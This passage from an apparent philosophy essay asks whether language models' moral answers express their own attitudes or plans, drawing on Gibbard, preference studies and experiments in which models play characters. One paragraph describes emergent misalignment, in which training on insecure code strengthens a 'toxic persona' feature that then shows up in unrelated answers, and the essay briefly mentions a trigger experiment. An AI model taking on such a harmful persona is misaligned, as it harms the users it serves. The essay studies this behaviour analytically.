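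Such a gap doesn't show that a model's moral judgments express nothing. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that people's moral opinions about eating meat are only weakly correlated with what they eat, yet we don't usually conclude that they have no moral attitudes. OLMo-3 might be like the depressed man who doesn't answer his sister's letter. It might be using "right" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what people would say. Or, because it was told that it is Dana, it might be predicting what a frightened employee would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) proposes a way to begin separating these possibilities, by asking a model what is right, what people would do, and what it would do itself.

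### Whose attitude is it?

Suppose a model writes "It would be wrong to lie to him." A complete natural description would give all the numbers in the network and the words they produced, but it wouldn't identify which of the numbers, if any, amounted to a plan. For Gibbard, treating a process as a belief or a plan is interpretation, which is separate from description. *On Thinking How to Live* (2006) first describes a psychology of thinking and planning that some agents might have, then argues that ascribing it to human beings explains how we use concepts like "ought". We could similarly ask whether ascribing plans to a language model explains its behavior better than the alternatives do.

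Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice. A model that advises against an operation may think the operation is unlikely to work, or may think it likely to work but give great weight to the risk of death. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model separately for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which preferences would best explain the decision given those probabilities. This helps to separate the model's stance from its world model, provided we are already entitled to interpret its answers as beliefs and choices.

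A further difficulty is that language models can play characters. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model choose between outcomes while playing various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Nobody would say that both sets of answers express the model's own attitudes. But if its answers as Trump are a portrayal, its ordinary answers may be a portrayal too, of a helpful assistant. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict models' rankings from their internal activity, but this doesn't show that the rankings express the models' own attitudes, because a model that can answer as Trump must also work out Trump's ranking internally.

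Emergent misalignment may work similarly. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then activates on questions unrelated to code. On one reading, the model has learned to predict that the assistant is the kind of character who harms people. That is closer to a change in belief about who is speaking than to a change in what the model favours.

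We would have better reason to ascribe stable aims to a model if it ruled out the same options in every role and under pressure, and made an effort to avoid them. The evidence that models do this is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and in the middle of long programming tasks, but the models Zhou and Ackerman tested made no extra effort to bring about the outcomes they had chosen.

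Playing a character is compatible with having a plan, however. An actor who plays a thief gives the wallet back after the show, but a model that plays an assistant may send real emails and move real money, and it may have no other role to return to. If it reliably refuses to lie in this role, even when lying would help it finish a task, we can explain its conduct by saying it has ruled out lying. Its sentences about what to do could then express something like a plan in Gibbard's sense. None of the models in these experiments has clearly shown such a reliable refusal.

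The trigger experiment, the simulated assembly and the two versions of Llama provide the most direct evidence on causal settling. In each, the model's knowledge stays roughly the same while its choices or conduct change, so a present-day model's knowledge doesn't seem to fix its stance by itself. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found is only weak evidence that it does, until someone separates the effect of knowledge from that of shared training. The coherence of the rankings and the size of GPT-4o's exchange rates aren't evidence either way, because a system could have coherent preferences of almost any kind, whatever it knew.
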